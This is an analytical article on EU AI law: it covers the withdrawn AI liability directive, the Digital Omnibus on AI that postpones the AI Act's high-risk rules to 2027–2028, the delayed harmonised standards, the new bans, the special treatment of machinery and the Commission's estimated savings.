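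How much the withdrawal hurts victims depends on what national courts already do. Peter Craddock, a partner at the law firm Keller and Heckman, told the IAPP that victims of AI discrimination can still sue under national law, and that outcomes don't usually differ greatly between countries. Access to evidence is less uniform. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a credit-scoring company keep its formula secret, while in 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against a government system for detecting welfare fraud. These were not ordinary damages claims, but they suggest that a victim's chance of finding out how a system works depends partly on where she lives.

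The directive would not have helped anyone immediately, because member states would have had two years to transpose it. The later postponement of the high-risk rules would have delayed the directive's benefits further. The proposal relied on those rules for the records that courts could order companies to disclose and for many of the breaches that counted as fault.

Calls for a new law resumed in October 2026, after AI agents caused harm in several incidents. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Benifei, who discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal. A week later, members of Parliament were again split over whether to bring liability rules back. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes one Green member as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Product liability law handles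 exploding chargers well, but it is harder to say who should pay when an agent causes harm during testing, before anyone has put it on the market. The Product Liability Directive would not normally apply, and the withdrawn directive would have helped only partly, because its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems.

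## The Digital Omnibus on AI: what was delayed, loosened and tightened

The Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules on 19 November 2025, four and a half months after its spokesman had ruled out a pause. The proposal became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. An omnibus law amends several others at once. This one mainly changes the AI Act, but it also amends the EU's aviation and machinery laws.

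### The missing standards

The Commission justified the delay mainly by the lack of harmonised standards. It had asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that work together on AI, to write them. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas the standards were to cover, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

The first deadline for the standards was April 2025, according to the standards committee's presentation in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The Commission updated its request that June. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the proposal, gives the new deadline as 31 August 2025 and notes that the standards bodies missed it. The committee's presentation instead gives August 2026, the month the high-risk rules were due to apply, which would have left companies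 no time to use the standards.

The committee blamed the technical complexity of the subject and the number of experts who were new to drafting standards. It also needed agreement among participants from more than 20 countries, including companies, researchers and consumer groups. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional shortcut in which the bodies skip the final vote if the consultation on a draft goes well, and leave any comments for the next edition. This saves time, but companies may have to adapt to a second edition soon after the first. The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, called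 for more openness.

The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 and was still the only one in October. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers the quality management system that every high-risk provider needs. It can help the maker of a hiring tool organise its compliance work, but it doesn't help the maker decide which error rates to compare between men and women. Following it gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has reviewed and listed it.

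### From flexible dates to fixed ones

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) tied the start of the high-risk rules to the Commission's confirmation that enough standards, substitute specifications or guidelines were available to support companies. The rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after that confirmation and to Annex I systems after twelve. Without it, they would still apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028.

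Parliament and the Council kept the two final dates and dropped the flexible start. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires Annex III systems such as the hiring tool to comply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, 12 months later. Companies can now plan around a known date, but the delay is the longest the Commission's proposal allowed. Under that proposal, if the Commission had declared the support ready on 1 January 2027, the hiring tool's duties would have begun that July. The new dates also will not change if the standards are late again.

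The delay will in effect exempt some products permanently. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start have to comply only if their design changes significantly. The 2024 Act contained the same exception, but the later start lets more products qualify. A company that launches a ranking tool in November 2027 can keep selling that version after the rules start without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exception's effect will depend on how often companies redesign their software and which changes regulators consider significant.

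The amendment had to be in force by 2 August 2026, when the original rules would otherwise have taken effect. Talks between Parliament and the Council failed in April over industrial AI, meaning AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The two sides reached a deal on 7 May. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved the text on 29 June, and it became law six days before the August deadline.

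### What else changed

Parliament and the Council made some of the Commission's proposals stricter. The Commission wanted to end companies' duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI, and the duty to register Annex III systems that qualify for an exemption. The final law keeps weaker versions of both. It also gives existing generative AI systems four extra months to start marking their output, instead of the six the Commission proposed. Parliament and the Council added two new bans, but also some relief the Commission had not proposed, including the change for machinery.

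| | Rule | 2024 Act | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delayed** | High-risk duties, Annex III | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| | High-risk duties, Annex I | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| | National sandboxes | Ready by 2 August 2026 | Ready by 2 August 2027 |
| | Marking of AI output by systems already on the market | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
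| **Loosened** | "Safety component" | Broad definition | Excludes AI used only for convenience, performance and similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger people |
| | AI literacy | Ensure a sufficient level among staff | Take measures to support it, with no guaranteed level |
| | Registration of exempt Annex III systems | Full entry in the EU database | Shorter entry |
| | Mid-sized companies | Same treatment as large ones | Simpler documentation and lower maximum fines |
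| | Machinery | AI Act applies directly | Machinery law applies, with AI rules to be added |
| **Left alone** | General-purpose models | Documentation, copyright and systemic-risk duties | Same duties |
| **Tightened** | "Nudifier" apps and AI-made child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| | AI Office | Limited role in supervising AI systems | Sole supervisor of many systems, with powers to inspect and fine |

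The new definition of a safety component may clarify the law more than it reduces obligations. It makes clear that software which only shortens the wait for a lift is not a safety component, unless a fault in it could injure passengers.

The relief for smaller firms addresses the best-founded complaint about the Act, its fixed costs. The 2024 Act let only microenterprises use a simplified quality management system. The amendment extends this option to all small and medium-sized firms that have no partner or linked companies. The Commission estimated that this would help about 7,000 more businesses. These firms still need Commission guidelines on which parts of the system they may simplify.

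Another change loosens a privacy rule to reduce discrimination. Employers and the makers of lower-risk systems may now use sensitive data to find and correct bias, under the same safeguards that the 2024 Act set for high-risk providers. For instance, an employer could check whether a tool that ranks job applicants disadvantages those of a particular ethnic origin. The Commission had proposed allowing this where "necessary", but Parliament and the Council insisted on "strictly necessary". The amendment doesn't require anyone to run such checks, and the Act won't require the tool's provider to run them until December 2027.

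The new bans cover AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. They also cover general image generators that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. A deployer violates the bans only by using a system to make such material.

The AI Office now has sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a model developer's chatbot, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including border control and the courts. Many companies and governments had asked for more central supervision, which spares a chatbot developer from dealing with up to 27 national regulators. The Commission expected the Office to supervise at least 230 systems, plus up to 100 in online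 platforms, and to need 53 more staff. Whether supervision becomes stricter in practice will depend on whether the Office gets those staff.

For the general-purpose models themselves, the amendment changes only how the Commission handles codes of practice. The Commission can no longer make a code valid across the EU, but it must publish its assessment of whether each code is adequate. Its power to fine model providers began in August 2026 as planned.

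### A forklift that brakes by itself

The dispute over industrial AI ended with special treatment for machinery. Suppose a forklift uses AI to stop when someone steps into its path. If the braking system counted as high-risk under the 2024 Act, the manufacturer would have had to meet both the machinery rules and the AI Act's requirements.

The amendment moves machinery into the part of Annex I that covers cars and aircraft, to which the AI Act applies only indirectly. The Commission must therefore add AI rules to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself but Parliament or the Council can block. Those rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must offer a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as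 the requirements for other Annex I systems.

If the Commission meets that deadline, the manufacturer will face much the same demands as before, but in one law instead of two. If it is late, the general safety rules for machines will apply to the forklift without any specific rules on training data or human oversight of AI. A delay is a realistic risk, since the Commission has already missed its deadline for the guidelines on high-risk classification.

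The list of duties to carry over also omits deployers' duties. The AI Act will not require a warehouse that uses the forklift to put a trained person in charge of oversight, although workplace-safety law still applies.

### What the Commission expected to save

The Commission estimated that its proposal would save €297 million to €433 million a year. More than half of that would come from dropping the AI-literacy duty. The Commission calculated that about 222,750 EU companies with at least ten employees used AI, and assumed that each would save €1,000 a year, or €222.75 million in total.

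The delay to the high-risk rules accounted for another €68 million to €204 million of the estimated savings. In 2021 the Commission had estimated that high-risk providers would together spend €200 million to €600 million a year on compliance and verification. It now assumed that these costs would be 34% higher without standards, and counted avoiding the increase as a saving. Relief for mid-sized firms, the end of registration for exempt systems and lower staffing needs in national authorities added about €6 million.

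These figures are rough. The 34% comes from 44 survey responses from companies that had volunteered to apply parts of the Act early. The 40% who gave no figure appear to have been counted as expecting no increase, so the 34% may be too low. The €1,000 for AI literacy is an assumption, and the final law kept a softer version of the duty. Without that item, the estimate falls to between €74 million and €210 million. The savings from the delay would end once the standards were available.

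Even the Commission's upper figure is only about 0.05% of the €791 billion in value added that it attributes to the EU's information and communications technology sector. That is too little to noticeably narrow Europe's productivity gap with the US.

### Too little change or too much

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the amendment has only given Brussels more time. The changes are largely cosmetic for Annex III systems. From December 2027, the hiring tool's provider will have much the same duties as under the 2024 Act. The description is less true of machinery, which the Act no longer directly governs.

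Some companies mainly wanted time. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, whose credit-scoring systems are on the Annex III list, welcomed the delay. The banks still had to tell customers about their chatbots from August 2026.

Trade unions, digital-rights groups and data-protection authorities argue that people are losing protection. In the Commission's consultations, unions and campaign groups warned against lowering the Act's safeguards, and consumer associations said a slowdown would discourage companies from investing in compliance. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), published during the negotiations, criticised the Commission for presenting substantive changes as technical, estimating savings one-sidedly and failing to produce a comprehensive impact assessment.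 The Commission had said there were no policy options worth comparing in such an assessment, but it could have compared delaying all the high-risk duties with delaying only those that depend on standards.

The European Parliament says the amendment keeps the Act's main provisions and risk-based approach. The Commission accepted that a delay could postpone the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, but considered this proportionate because applying the rules without standards might be unworkable or extremely expensive. This argument, like the companies' case for a pause, justifies delaying only the duties that depend on standards. Raposo is therefore mostly right about what providers of Annex III systems must do after 2027, but the rights groups are also right about what people lose in the meantime.

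### Pressure since the amendment

In a speech in September 2026, von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier AI, the most capable models. The amendment did not change the AI Act's duties on those models, and those duties do not limit how fast companies may build more capable ones.

In November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's envoy for industrial AI, published a blueprint. Critics of his appointment saw a conflict of interest because he also chairs the German industrial group Siemens. The dispute matters because the Commission still has to decide much of what industrial companies must do. It must write the AI rules for machinery and, by August 2027, specify where products such as lifts and medical devices can be spared AI Act duties because their own safety laws protect people equally well.

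On the same day as the AI amendment, the Commission proposed a separate data omnibus that would change the GDPR and several other digital laws.
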